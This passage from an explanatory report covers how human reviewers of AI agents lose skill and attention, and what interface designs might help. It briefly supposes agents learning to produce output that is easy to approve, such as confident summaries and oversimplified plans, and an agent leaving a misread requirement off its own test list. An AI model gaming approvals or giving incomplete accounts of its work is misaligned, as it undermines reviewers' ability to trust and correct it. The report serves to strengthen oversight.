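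Over months, people who delegate a task also get less practice at it and become less able to judge the result. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a possible feedback loop, which they have not measured. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, careless approvals would reward output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. That would make careful review even harder.

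There is evidence that people lose skill when they use AI, but it is mostly short-term. *Study: How AI Use Worsens Problem-Solving Skills* (heise online) reports on experiments in which people solved problems with AI for around ten minutes and then worked alone. They gave up more often and did worse than people who had never had the AI. The harm appeared among those who had asked for complete solutions, but not among those who had asked for help or clarification. Participants seem to have chosen how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

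People may not notice the decline. MIT News reports that in research on AI help with judging news, about a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at detection while their performance fell. But none of this shows how a year of supervising agents affects a professional. In the coding experiment, people who often delegated work to agents were neither better nor worse than others at catching silent defects, though with 36 participants the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

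### Where better interfaces could help

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools would help, but doubt they are enough. Explanations require reviewers to pay critical attention, which heavy use of agents may weaken, and no interface can make up for a reviewer's exhaustion or lack of subject knowledge. The authors also recommend breaks, regular practice without AI, and planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them.

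The coding experiment gives some of the best reasons for optimism about interfaces. When people checked something specific to the task's requirements, they fixed the defect in 26 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 31 when they didn't. Steering everyone towards such checks is a more modest goal than making people vigilant all day, but these figures don't prove that it would work as well, because better programmers may simply have chosen better checks.

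Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an interface could show what passing tests do and do not establish, and point out untested requirements. For the billing function, it might display "Tested: charges, cancellations. Not tested: refunds." The programmer would then know to test refunds next. The list should come from the written requirements and the recorded tests, because an agent that misinterpreted the refund requirement might also leave it off the list.

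Experiments with decision aids offer more direct support. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), people made a choice before seeing the recommendation of an AI that was always right. Their choices matched the AI's 80 to 95 per cent of the time when they had information about the state of the world, compared with 60 to 85 per cent without it. This shows that the information improved their judgement, but the experiment couldn't test whether it helped them detect AI errors, since the AI made none. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) reports another experiment, in which such information helped people work out when the AI was wrong and in what situations. An incompatible update invalidates this knowledge, and an operator with an independent view of the facts has a better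 chance of relearning it.

How much to condense that information is a separate design choice, and it matters for agents because their full records are too long to read. In the same series of experiments, task performance, shared awareness and trust held up whether the display was more or less abstract. An experiment by Narayanan and Feigh, published in February 2026 and listed by Gaube and colleagues, examines abstraction together with people's dependence on AI. This combination matters because people who have stopped forming their own views may need a different summary from independent reviewers.

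Participants who tried overseeing AI in the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) wanted to know the system's strengths and weaknesses, including its accuracy and how certain it was. They thought knowing so little about the AI made their own role harder to understand. For an agent, accuracy and certainty figures would need to be given separately for each kind of task and labelled with the model version they came from. Otherwise, they could mislead operators after the next update, as the outdated 96 per cent figure did in the heart-sound experiment.
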